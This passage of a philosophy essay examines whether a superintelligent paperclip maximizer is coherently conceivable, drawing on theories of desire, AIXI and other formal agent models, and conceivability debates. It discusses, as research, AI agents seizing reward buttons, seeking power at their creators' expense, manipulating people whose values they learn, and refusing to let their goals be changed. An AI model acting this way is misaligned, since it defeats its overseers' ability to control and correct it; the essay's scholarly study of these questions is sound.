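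The parallel with the mathematicians is only partial, because applause cannot make a theorem true, whereas on Dennett's view a sufficiently rich pattern of behaviour does make it true that the machine wants paperclips. But the pattern has to extend well beyond the imagined scene. Robert Stalnaker, who defends a closely related view, defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A disposition covers circumstances that never arise, so the imaginer has to settle what the machine would do if the engineer begged it to stop, or if it could get more paperclips by letting another machine replace it. Begging would stop a machine that wanted only to please her, but not a paperclip maximizer.

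Whether this settles the matter is disputed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that many slightly different attributions may give identical predictions in the situations we care about, and that there may be no fact about which is right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that goal-directedness is an objective measure, since it tells us only how well a formal model fits a system. These objections do less damage to the imagined agent than they may seem to. If the machine makes paperclips only as a means to something else, there will normally be some circumstance in which making them doesn't serve that further goal, and the imaginer can specify what the machine does then. On Dennett's view, attributions that predict the same behaviour in every circumstance are hardly rivals. They remain a problem for anyone who thinks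 that the usefulness of attributing a goal is only evidence that the system has it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) allows for this weaker position when it calls the usefulness of ascribing agency "at least good evidence" that a system really is an agent.

John Searle held that none of these details could be enough. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quoted by MIRI, he argued that if we worry about a malicious superintelligence, its malice has to be real, and that "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." He also argued that Deep Blue, the computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of the board, the game or anything else. The hedonic theory of desire is narrower but has a similar result. It holds that an agent wants something only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when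 that thing seems to be the case.

On such a view, the factory scene could include every inner mechanism and disposition and still leave out the goal. The imaginer would have to add that the machine has experiences and that its wanting is a conscious state. This does not make the single-agent statement contradictory, because the statement does not require the agent to be a digital computer. Someone who agrees with Searle can imagine an agent with a biological brain, or whatever else consciousness requires, and a lifelong craving for paperclips, but cannot infer the craving from the factories.

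Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that most theories of desire do not require consciousness. They argue that if aliens made contact with us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they had experiences. Bostrom says that his definition of superintelligence is noncommittal about consciousness, and a footnote in his book sets aside whether a machine could have "true intentionality", or thoughts that are really about things. MIRI also leaves these questions open, arguing that a person trapped on a human chessboard, trying not to be crushed by a robotic knight under Deep Blue's control, would care which outcomes Deep Blue tends to promote and not whether it meets some definition of "chess player".

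That is a good reason not to be reassured by Searle, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the word "goal". Someone who wants to avoid the dispute can use the word in a thinner sense. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, uses "want" in a purely behaviourist sense. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), finds it less controversial to say that an AI system has goals than that it has beliefs, because people do not usually think that a goal requires a mind, and even a thermostat plausibly has a goal. He describes language models as quasi-agents with "quasi-desires" in the abstract of a talk at the Simons Foundation, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. The factory scene is much easier to complete if "final goal" is used in a thin sense, but the imaginer must then give up any picture of a mind that longs for paperclips,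 even if that picture made the agent seem so vivid.

### Picturing the reasoning or only its results

The word "superintelligent" raises the same difficulty. People mostly picture what the intelligence achieves, such as factories that appear overnight and opposing armies that lose every battle. These achievements are evidence of great intelligence, but they could also result from incompetent opponents, a long run of luck, or a store of advanced technology that an earlier civilization left behind.

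Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is a skill, and a skill shows itself in success across many circumstances. So the imaginer can rule out luck as before, by adding that the machine would also have succeeded against better opponents and with worse tools. This seems enough to make it true that the machine is extremely capable, but it doesn't specify how the machine succeeds.

If the agent's thoughts are better than any human's in kind, a human cannot imagine the reasoning itself, since anyone who could rehearse those thoughts would be as clever as the agent. When Bostrom took questions in the *Science AMA Series* (2014), a reader made a related point by asking why our guesses about superintelligence should be any better than those of a bear that wrote a book about "superbears". The bear would imagine them larger and stronger, with bigger claws, and would never conceive of a human being. A partial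 answer is that a bear could perhaps conceive of a creature that gets what it wants far more reliably than bears do. Humans fit that description, though the bear would have no idea how they do it.

We can imagine the agent's method by picturing a thousand excellent engineers who do a thousand years of work in an afternoon. We can then understand each step, because an engineer might take it. But this reasoning is modelled on that of people, who are curious, get bored, argue with colleagues and want many things besides paperclips. The imaginer then removes those motives and assumes that the reasoning stays as good as it was. That may be true, but it is exactly what a sceptic about the paperclip maximizer doubts, so imagining the agent this way gives the sceptic no reason to change their mind.

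MIRI instead compares the agent Bostrom has in mind to a Deep Blue with expertise over arbitrary arrangements of physical objects rather than chess pieces. This helps because we can understand a chess program's method without being able to find its moves. The program considers possible moves, evaluates the positions they lead to, and picks a move that leads to a good one. It has no curiosity or boredom for us to subtract, and we can state its goal in a word. MIRI concedes that a machine for the physical world would need more general and efficient ways of choosing what to do, and would have to learn the rules of different environments as it went along. A chess program gets its rules from its programmers. Someone imagining the more general machine knows what its methods would have to achieve but has only a sketchy idea of what they would be.

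If superb reasoning conflicts with an exclusive devotion to paperclips, the conflict would presumably arise somewhere in the agent's methods. Someone who imagines only the results would miss it, just as someone who pictures the ruler-and-compass construction of a regular nineteen-sided polygon as a tangle of arcs misses the step that cannot work.

### Which gaps are harmless

Every thought experiment leaves out nearly all the details of the situation it describes. As Chalmers says, people who imagine a situation usually leave its microphysical details unspecified and judge that they could fill these in if they had to. This makes van Inwagen's demand for detail hard to apply consistently. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that his argument also works against everyday claims about what is possible, and so threatens a much wider scepticism than he wants. For example, nobody who thinks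 that a table could have stood two feet to the left has imagined the atoms of the floor underneath it. In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri instead raise two problems for the account of imagining that van Inwagen's argument takes from Stephen Yablo.

The number of missing details therefore matters less than what they are. We can call a gap harmless if we have good reason to think that some way of filling it would leave the situation coherent and the statement true. The colour of the paperclips, the planet's name, who built the machine and the weight of the flying pig are all harmless gaps. The inner structure of transparent iron is a harmful gap, because whether iron lets light through depends on how its atoms and electrons are arranged, and we have no idea which arrangement would make it transparent.

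By this standard, the gap between an instrumental and a final goal looks harmless. We know from our own lives that a creature can want something for its own sake, and we can describe in any detail we like what the machine would do once paperclips no longer pleased anyone. Imagining that the machine wants only paperclips is harder, because no human being has a single final goal, and we would have to exclude all other hidden interests, such as an interest in distant moons. A general rule that in every circumstance the machine does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips could exclude them all at once, and formal models of agents have rules of this form. Searle's gap is harmless only if we have good reason to think that a conscious being could have such a narrow desire, and people who collect things with great passion make that easier to believe.

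The gap in the reasoning is more serious. People could conceive of a good chess player long before anyone knew how a brain plays chess, but they had met good chess players, so they knew that some way of filling the gap existed. Nobody has met a mind that reasons far better than any human about everything and wants only paperclips. Deep Blue is a partial precedent, since it beat the world champion with no aim except to win, but its intelligence was limited to chess.

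For most people, the single-agent statement is prima facie positively conceivable. The judgment also survives a fair amount of reflection, because an imaginer can answer each rival reading of the factory by adding a detail, and no added detail has produced a contradiction. No one can claim as much for transparent iron. The judgment is still less secure than the one about the flying pig, because the imaginer cannot yet say what the superior reasoning would consist of, and so cannot check whether a mind could reason that way and care only about paperclips.

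## Formal models of agents that can be given different goals

Someone who imagines the paperclip factory can say what the machine achieves but not how it reasons. A mathematical definition of an agent fills part of this gap by giving a rule that determines what the agent does in every circumstance, and a skeptic can check the rule term by term. Trying to draw every line would show Menzies' geometer that the nineteen-sided construction fails, and a formal definition tests an imagined agent in a similar way.

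A definition can pass this test and still define the wrong thing. Chalmers requires that an imagined situation verify a statement, and this requirement applies to formulas as much as to stories. Even if a formula is coherent, we have to ask whether anything that satisfied it would be superintelligent and have maximizing paperclips as its only final goal.

### A planner with a replaceable goal

Suppose a machine has to choose among three plans. Its world model is a short table that predicts what each plan would produce.

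| Plan | Paperclips | Stamps | Complete packs of one paperclip and one stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 25 | 20 | 20 |

The machine's search procedure scores each plan by the machine's goal and keeps the plan with the highest score. It picks B if the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, A if the goal is stamps, and C if the goal is complete packs. The predictions and the procedure are the same for all three goals. Only the column in which the procedure looks up the scores changes, and it compares three numbers in each case.

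Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer needs to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would yield. He draws on David Hume's observation that statements about what is the case differ in kind from statements about what ought to be. The table's prediction that plan B yields 40 paperclips and 5 stamps is true or false regardless of the machine's goal, so a machine whose only goal is stamps can make it just as well. Neither machine has to judge whether paperclips are worth having.

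The example also illustrates what Yudkowsky calls the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form is the claim that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no peculiar complication or inefficiency in its design, and that its only difficulty is working out how to make paperclips.

So prediction, search and a goal can be separate parts of one coherent agent, and we can change the goal without changing the other two. We also don't have to guess the goal from behaviour, as we did with the factory, because we know which score the machine is using. If we knew only that it picked A, its goal might be to get stamps or to have as few paperclips as possible.

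The planner is not intelligent. A person thought of the three plans, made the predictions and decided to give paperclips and stamps a column each. A superintelligent agent would have to do all of this itself. Since it could not predict everything, it would have to choose what to find out, and its goal would affect the choice. A sceptic may suspect that an agent interested only in paperclips would learn too little. Yudkowsky replies that the agent does not need to value knowledge for its own sake. If a critic can see that ignorance of electromagnetism would leave the agent with fewer paperclips, an agent at least as clever as the critic can see it too, and will study electromagnetism. This is a good reply, but the table does not support it, because the planner only looks up numbers and never has to decide what to study.

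### AIXI

To get closer to superintelligence, we need a model in which the agent learns how its world works. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced one in 2000 under the name AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version in one line. With $i$ for the current cycle and $n$ for the last, it reads:

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a_i}\sum_{o_i,\,r_i}\cdots\max_{a_n}\sum_{o_n,\,r_n}\,[r_i+\cdots+r_n]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\cdots a_n)\,=\,o_1r_1\cdots o_nr_n}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

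AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it acts, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $i$ and $n$ | The current cycle and the last cycle of AIXI's life |
| $a_i$ | AIXI's action in cycle $i$ |
| $o_i$ and $r_i$ | The observation and the reward that the environment returns in cycle $i$ |
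| $q$ | A program that might describe how the environment works |
| $U$ | A universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program; here it runs $q$ with AIXI's actions as input |
| $\ell(q)$ | The length of the program $q$ in bits |
| $2^{-\ell(q)}$ | The weight of $q$, which halves with every extra bit |
| $\sum$ | A sum, over possible observations and rewards or over programs |
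| $\max$ and $\arg\max$ | The highest score that any action can get, and the action that gets it |

The formula is easiest to read from the right. AIXI considers every program that would have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far, given its actions, and gives more weight to shorter programs. It learns by dropping programs that its experience contradicts. For each possible future, AIXI adds up the weights of the programs that predict it and multiplies the result by the total reward in that future. It then evaluates the alternating sums and maxima from the last cycle back to the present one. The sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima select the best action in each cycle.

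Suppose one cycle remains, AIXI can press a left or a right button, and only two programs fit its history (in fact there would be infinitely many). A 3-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right, and a 5-bit program predicts the opposite. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Pressing left scores 1/8 and pressing right scores 1/32, so AIXI presses left.

AIXI's goal enters the calculation only through the bracketed sum of rewards, $[r_i+\cdots+r_n]$. If a teacher who has been rewarding paperclips starts to reward stamps, AIXI's predictions adjust to the new pattern of rewards and it switches to making stamps, without any change to the formula. We can also replace the bracketed sum with another function of AIXI's actions and perceptions. The universal machine, the weights and the alternating sums and maxima stay the same, because none of them refers to the agent's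 goal.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, carry out this replacement for a wide class of goals. Their utility function assigns a number to each possible history of actions and percepts, and doesn't need rewards. They show that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make hardly any difference to its value. Their example of what can go wrong without continuity is an agent that gets a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, with a reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it does so in cycle *t*. The agent ought to take the action eventually, but it always does better to wait one more cycle, so no policy is best. A paperclip maximizer with an endless future would have the same problem if it could always increase its total output by delaying production another year. The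 problem can't arise in Hutter's formula because AIXI has a last cycle.

Small-scale experiments with programs have confirmed a little of this. Hutter reports that the same program, an approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play TicTacToe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The program was far from superintelligent, and doing well at a small game is a narrow goal.

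Hutter also claims that AIXI is free of internal contradictions by construction. If the possible actions, observations and rewards are finite in number, and AIXI runs for a finite number of cycles, then it always has finitely many options to compare, and at least one has the highest score. Hutter does not discuss Chalmers' distinctions, but this argument is better evidence for AIXI's negative conceivability than a failure to find a contradiction, because a contradiction in the definition would be a contradiction in ordinary mathematics.

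### What AIXI leaves out

No computer could run AIXI. Adding up the weights exactly would require identifying which programs will eventually reproduce the observed history and which will run forever without doing so, and Turing proved that no program can always determine this. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, which means a program could produce a series of approximations that eventually settle on the right value, but without any way to confirm that they had settled.

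Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore defined a computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, which he claims is more intelligent than any other agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most time *t*. AIXI*tl* itself takes time of the order of *t*·2^*l*. For programs of up to 320 bits, the length of forty characters of text, 2^*l* is about 10^96.

Whether it matters that AIXI is uncomputable depends on what we are trying to conceive of. Bostrom's thesis is about logical possibility, and a rule can be well defined even if no computer could follow it. But AIXI is not a program, so it isn't one of the minds that Yampolskiy counts. To imagine it at work, we have to imagine a device that does what Turing proved no computer can do, and we may only be supposing that such a device exists. AIXI*tl* avoids this problem because it is an ordinary program, though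 an impractically slow one.

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two computers that exchange actions and percepts, each with a work tape that the other cannot access. A real machine's memory and processors are part of its environment, where a flood or a rival could damage them. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* warns that an agent whose only goal is to maximize expected reward may be unable to become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. AIXI's hypotheses do allow percepts to stop, and some researchers interpret this as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that such a stop and death tend to coincide. Anyone who imagines AIXI running the paperclip factory therefore has to change its definition and check again that the result is coherent.

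### Reward signals and paperclips

AIXI maximizes a number that it receives as input. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. If they press it for paperclips, AIXI will make paperclips, but only as a means to rewards and only for as long as that is the best way to get them. Wyeth and Hutter think that AIXI would arguably seek power for the sake of its rewards, even at its creators' expense, whatever the creators chose to reward. AIXI's definition therefore implies something similar to one rival reading of the factory, in which the machine wanted only to please an engineer.

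Suppose the planner's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips its camera registers, and add a plan D, in which it makes no paperclips and holds a photograph of a thousand of them in front of the camera. D scores 1,000, so the planner picks it over B. If the goal is instead to maximize the number of paperclips that exist, D scores 0 and the planner still picks B.

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should apply a utility function itself instead of waiting for rewards from outside. He called such an agent an observation-utility maximizer, and *Embedded Agency* discusses it under that name. The agent predicts the outcome of each action and scores it with its own utility function. It would gain nothing by seizing the reward button, because it is not trying to increase the reward signal.

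If the designers are unsure which function they want, the agent can maximize the average of several candidates, weighting each by its probability. The score of a predicted history *h* is the sum, over all candidates *u*, of P(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*h*), where P(*u* | *h*) is the probability that *u* is the right function given that history. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a related design, in which rewards are evidence about the true utility function. A chess program of this kind may start out uncertain about which positions count as wins and infer this from its rewards.

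None of this yet gives us an agent that wants paperclips in the world, because Dewey's functions, like Wyeth and Hutter's, score histories of actions and observations. Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects to another such proposal on the ground that its function still covers only what the agent can see, not what is happening outside it. The objection may be answerable, since a history includes the agent's own actions, and a designer could give a low score to any history in which the agent holds up the photograph. But the designer would then need a rule for estimating how many paperclips exist from any history, however strange, and such a rule is itself a model of the world.

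Attaching the goal to AIXI's own hypotheses is no easier. They are arbitrary programs that reproduce the observations and rewards, and nothing in them is labelled "paperclip". *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) points out that AIXI's model of the environment has no states to which values could be bound. One program might simulate atoms while another made the same predictions by a method no physicist would recognize, and someone would have to decide what counts as a paperclip in each. The planner avoided this problem only because a person had labelled its columns. Yudkowsky agrees that it would not be easy to make AIXI*tl* care about diamonds in its environment, but adds that his thesis needs only one suitable design for each goal, which need not be AIXI*tl*.

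*Embedded Agency* points out a further problem with learning what to value, which is that an agent that learns its utility function from people might be motivated to drug them to make its job easier. Engineers who want a machine to serve human values have to take this seriously, but it is less of an obstacle to conceiving of a paperclip maximizer, which does not have to learn from people if it has its utility function from the start.

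### Bad priors and the word "superintelligent"

AIXI can serve as a model of Bostrom's agent only if it is also superintelligent. How well it acts depends on the weights it gives to programs, which depend on the universal machine *U*, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. When the task is only to predict a sequence of digits that some program generates, the choice of machine matters little, because switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

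Their main tool is what they call a dogmatic prior. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. They give this environment nearly all the prior weight. In their proof it gets 1/(1 + ε), and the ordinary mixture of environments gets the remaining ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.01, AIXI is about 99% confident that deviating leads to zero reward forever. Deviating is then worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because the punishing environment looks exactly like the ordinary mixture until the agent deviates.

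An AIXI with such a prior can do worse than random guessing. If the prior commits it to a policy that predicts only every third binary digit correctly, it will get fewer digits right than someone tossing a coin, who would get about half.

Leike and Hutter use Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is the average reward an agent earns across all computable environments, weighted by a prior. They prove that whichever prior the measure uses, some version of AIXI with a different prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, a result they call "Some AIXIs are Stupid". With a suitable prior in the measure, a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives a prior that prevents AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

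These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter suggest regarding the universal machines behind them as unnatural. But they also report that a notable attempt to say which machines are natural failed, and that AIXI has no remaining non-trivial optimality proof that is independent of the choice of machine. Extra exploration helps, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, but the exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

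So a situation doesn't contain a superintelligent agent just because it contains an AIXI. Someone imagining the situation must also assume that *U* is a reasonable choice, and then expect the agent to do much better than people in a world like ours. That expectation may be right, but it doesn't follow from the definition of AIXI.

However, the result gives no reason to think that making paperclips is a worse goal than any other. A dogmatic prior would cripple an agent rewarded for helping people just as thoroughly as one rewarded for making paperclips.

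### From unlimited agents to real ones

Yudkowsky uses formulas like these to argue against the view that all minds must end up with some particular goal, such as their own survival. Researchers can write down agents that have unlimited computing power and are larger than their environments, and can give them any goal, so the view is false of these agents.

An opponent can still claim that minds with limited computing power are different. Yudkowsky argues that the opponent must then believe that someone could scale the formula down to a realistic size if the agent's goal was to protect all sapient life, but not if its goal was to make paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect such a difference. He concedes that the simplest formulas describe agents that cannot modify themselves, a limitation that later work has tried to remove.

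This weakens the opponent's position somewhat, but "no known reason" again means that a search has found nothing. An agent larger than its environment can also do without much of what makes a limited agent intelligent. It considers everything, so it never has to decide which possibilities to ignore, which questions to leave alone or when to stop thinking. If a devotion to paperclips did interfere with great intelligence, we might expect to see the interference in these decisions, which the unlimited agent doesn't have to make.

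In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong first tries to get from unlimited agents to real ones, then considers what people could build. He begins by pairing any measurable goal with a reward signal, which rewards the agent for bringing about states of the world that satisfy the goal. AIXI will then pursue that goal at least as well as any other reward maximizer, up to a constant. A supercomputer outside the universe that knew the laws of physics could do something similar by advising an obedient agent inside it.

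Armstrong then imagines such a super-agent designing an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the super-agent's goals. With its vast intelligence, the super-agent would find the most effective design. Armstrong thinks it does not matter that the super-agent is impossible in practice, because if it could succeed in the thought experiment, the AI it designed could exist.

Armstrong argues that anyone who rejects the conclusion must hold that, for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm with that goal can exist. Then neither a designer with unlimited resources nor a human society with a million years to work on it could produce one, and no training or evolutionary pressure could either. A rich society that badly wanted to achieve G would also be unable to, which seems to him to contradict everything we know about human nature.

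The super-agent adds less to this argument than it seems to. A perfect search finds the best design there is, but if no design combines great intelligence with G, even the best one will be poor. The most effective design for making paperclips might be a brilliant machine with some other final goal, which makes paperclips in exchange for what it wants.

The determined society raises the same problem. Armstrong allows that a threat from some powerful being might motivate people, in which case G would be a means to their survival. He can still say that the society has the goal, because he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. His argument therefore supports the general statement better if "goal" has this thin sense than if it means what an agent pursues for its own sake.

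A draft that Armstrong posted online called AIXI the best possible maximizer of utility functions. One commenter objected that AIXI can maximize only a sensory reward channel, and that it would need major rewriting before anyone could give it a utility function over the future of its environment. The published version refers only to reward maximizers. Another reader respected the mathematics but was nervous about basing philosophical claims on speculative formalisms, because a word's meaning may shift between the formalism and the philosophical claim. The change from "utility function" to "reward signal" suggests that this worry was reasonable.

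Someone else thought that Armstrong's list of consequences made the opposing view look bolder than it is. A critic of the thesis has to claim only that all the consequences hold for some goal, which is much weaker than the rash claim that they all hold for a goal picked arbitrarily.

A further reply proposed the more modest thesis that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal. This suits the paperclip maximizer, since it is easy to conceive of a dim machine devoted to paperclips. But the sceptic doubts that the dim machine could become brilliant and keep its goal. One commenter suggested that an agent may need a talent for solving confusing philosophical problems to improve itself beyond a certain level, and that this talent may reliably lead to one particular goal. Another asked why anyone should find this more plausible than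 the same claim about mathematical talent. AIXI can't settle the dispute, because it never improves itself.

### Which goals the models cover

The formal models support a restricted version of the general statement. For any goal expressible as a continuous function of what an agent does and perceives, there is a well-defined rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected value by that goal, given a prior over possible environments. Wyeth and Hutter give a mathematical argument for this, so it is much better supported than a first impression. It is also positively conceivable in Chalmers' sense, at least for someone who understands the formula, because that person can work out which actions the rule would select in any small example and see how they change with the goal.

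This version automatically excludes some troublesome goals. A function of actions and percepts cannot refer to the reasoning behind the actions, so it cannot express Yudkowsky's goal of making paperclips for some reason other than valuing them. Nor can it refer directly to the agent's intelligence, and Armstrong had to exclude goals that do so with a separate clause. He also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. An unlimited agent could handle such a goal, so this exclusion matters only for real agents.

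Armstrong does, however, allow impossible goals, and gives the example of an agent that wants to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. If classical logic is consistent, this goal ranks all outcomes equally, as the one about the apples did. We can still write it as a function that is 0 for every history, so the formal model counts the agent as having a goal.

To get from the restricted version to the single-agent statement, we would have to add a prior that makes the rule far outperform people, a way to define paperclips in the agent's own model of the world, and a version of the rule that could run on a machine inside that world. Nobody seems to have derived a contradiction from any of these additions, and none is obviously harder for paperclips than for other physical objects. But we cannot yet write them down as we can write down AIXI, so anyone imagining the agent has to go back to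 assuming that they are possible.

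## What ideal conceivability would require

Someone who has imagined the paperclip factory, answered the rival readings of it and worked through the formal models can fairly claim that the single-agent statement survives reflection. To show that it is ideally conceivable, they would also have to show that no better reasoning would change that conclusion, including reasoning by much cleverer people and objections that nobody has thought of yet.

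### Two definitions of the ideal

A theory of conceivability needs some ideal of this kind because what a person can conceive of depends on what they know, but what is possible does not. *Conceivability and Possibility* (Feng 2017) presents this mismatch as the standard objection to treating conceivability as a guide to possibility.

Chalmers considers two ways to remove the mismatch. One is to ask what an ideal reasoner would find, as Menzies does with his ideal conceiver. Dantas (2017) does the same in *Ideal reasoners don't believe in zombies*, because he finds the phrase "ideal rational reflection" too unclear to use without a precise model of the reasoner.

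Chalmers avoids this route because there may be no best possible reasoner, and arithmetic gives some reason to take his doubt seriously. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms, those axioms leave some true sentence of arithmetic unproved. A reasoner who adds that sentence as an axiom can prove more, but still can't prove some other true sentence. The same step can always be repeated, so for any reasoner of this kind, a better one is possible.

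The other way, which Chalmers prefers, is to require a justification that no better reasoning could defeat. He does not define good reasoning and doubts that anyone could do so completely, but he points out that the notion of a priori knowledge already depends on the same idealization. The sum of two particular billion-digit numbers is knowable a priori even if no human could add them by hand, because a less limited being could.

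We have to judge whether reasoning is better by ordinary standards, such as whether it notices contradictions and whether its steps follow, because "better" cannot mean "more accurate about what is possible", as Chalmers warned. Feng raises a similar worry about van Cleve's definition, on which a thinker conceives of something by seeing that it is possible.

### Conceptions that fail late

The Grim Reaper story seems coherent at first because people check it one reaper at a time. A version with finitely many reapers has no contradiction. If there are a thousand, the one with the earliest appointment kills you and the other 999 find you dead. The contradiction arises only when there are infinitely many reapers and none has the earliest appointment, so someone could check a thousand of them and find nothing wrong.

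Frege's error was harder to see. In a book published in 1893 he assumed, roughly, that every condition determines a set, namely the set of things that meet it. In 1902 Russell wrote to him about the condition "is not a member of itself". The set of planets meets this condition, since it is not a planet. The contradiction comes from the set of all sets that meet it. If this set is a member of itself, it fails the condition and so is not a member. If it is not a member of itself, it meets the condition and so is a member. The argument is a few sentences long, and Frege, one of the most careful logicians of his time, had missed it for at least nine years.

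Chalmers suggests that Frege's case may be a real example of a conception that survives careful reflection but fails under ideal reflection. He thinks there are extremely few others. If he is right, and if the same holds for artificial minds, the step from secunda facie to ideal conceivability is also small for Bostrom's agent.

But the record is less reassuring than it sounds, because it includes only the failures that somebody has found. Mathematicians find errors fairly reliably, since they can follow each other's proofs line by line, yet Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap. Philosophers rarely write out a thought experiment in enough detail for anyone to check it line by line. If some of the famous ones contained a deep contradiction, we might well not know.

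Many of the successes are also easy cases. A flying pig consists of familiar parts doing familiar things, but the paperclip maximizer is more like a design for a machine that nobody has built. People have imagined such machines in detail and been wrong. In the thirteenth century Villard de Honnecourt drew a wheel with hinged mallets around its rim. He expected it to turn by itself because more mallets would always hang on one side than on the other. But in a world that obeys Newton's laws, with constant gravity, no such wheel can gain energy from its own weights over a full turn, so the description of one that does is contradictory. The drawing shows where every mallet hangs but leaves out the calculation that reveals the contradiction.

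Bostrom's agent also has to reason about itself, and several surprising results in logic come from applying something to itself, such as Russell's set, Turing's proof about programs and Gödel's unprovable sentence. This is a reason to expect that conceptions of this sort will turn out, on later analysis, to be incoherent more often than conceptions of unusual animals, though it doesn't show that the agent is incoherent.

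### What a full conception would have to include

Chalmers does not apply his requirement of coherent detail to artificial agents, but a contradiction seems most likely to turn up in four details of such an agent.

Unlike AIXI, the agent must have *limited computing power*, so it has to decide what not to think about. It also needs *a model of itself*, since its own hardware is part of the world it is trying to fill with paperclips. This is harder than it seems, because Gödel proved that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If the agent will build a successor only after proving that everything the successor proves is true, it can never build one that uses the same axioms, since the proof would establish that those axioms are consistent. So it must either build successors with weaker axioms or adopt a less strict rule.

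Researchers have worked on such rules, and Yudkowsky reports that the most recent designs as of early 2017 described agents that reflect fully on themselves, keep their preferences and cope with uncertainty about mathematics. Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. For a size of 10, that is something like 2^(2^10) steps, or about 10^308. The designs are therefore far too slow to be designs for the agent that Bostrom's readers imagine. All of them leave the choice of goal open, so the difficulty is no greater for an agent that makes paperclips than for one that promotes human welfare.

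The third detail is *a goal that survives changes in the agent's picture of the world*. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a machine that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven and then discovers that heaven does not exist. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. A less drastic case would be a machine built by an eighteenth-century chemist to collect caloric, the fluid that many chemists then identified with heat. When the machine discovered that caloric did not exist, its goal would not determine whether it should collect energy, entropy (which fits parts of the old theory better), or nothing.

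A paperclip maximizer is in a better position, because physicists have revised their account of steel several times since the paperclip was invented and nobody has had trouble recognizing one. Other cases are harder. If the agent learned that the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many paperclips, it could not raise the total by making more, and would need something like Bostrom's restriction, which counts only the paperclips in its own future lightcone. An imaginer can add a rule for each case they think of, but in any other case the agent would have to extend the goal itself, and we might not be able to say whether it had kept the goal or replaced it with a similar one.

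The fourth is *the power to rewrite its own goals*, which calls for a longer discussion.

### Whether the agent would keep its goal

Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would refuse to become an agent that promotes the welfare of sapient life, because fewer paperclips would result. He compares this to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi does not want anyone to be murdered, and he expects that he would commit murders if he took the pill.

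If the agent keeps its goal, it will later choose whichever available action yields the most paperclips. If it switches to another goal, it will choose whichever action serves that goal best, which may yield as many paperclips but cannot yield more. So switching never gains paperclips and usually loses some. This argument assumes that the switch affects only the agent's own later choices.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby neglect a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Their claim is about what rationality requires, not about what any particular agent would do. The imaginer can respond by specifying that the agent ranks whole futures by the number of paperclips in them. Abandoning the goal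 is then an action like any other, and the agent will avoid it if it leads to a future with fewer paperclips. An agent that cared only about the immediate effects of its actions would not have this reason to keep its goal.

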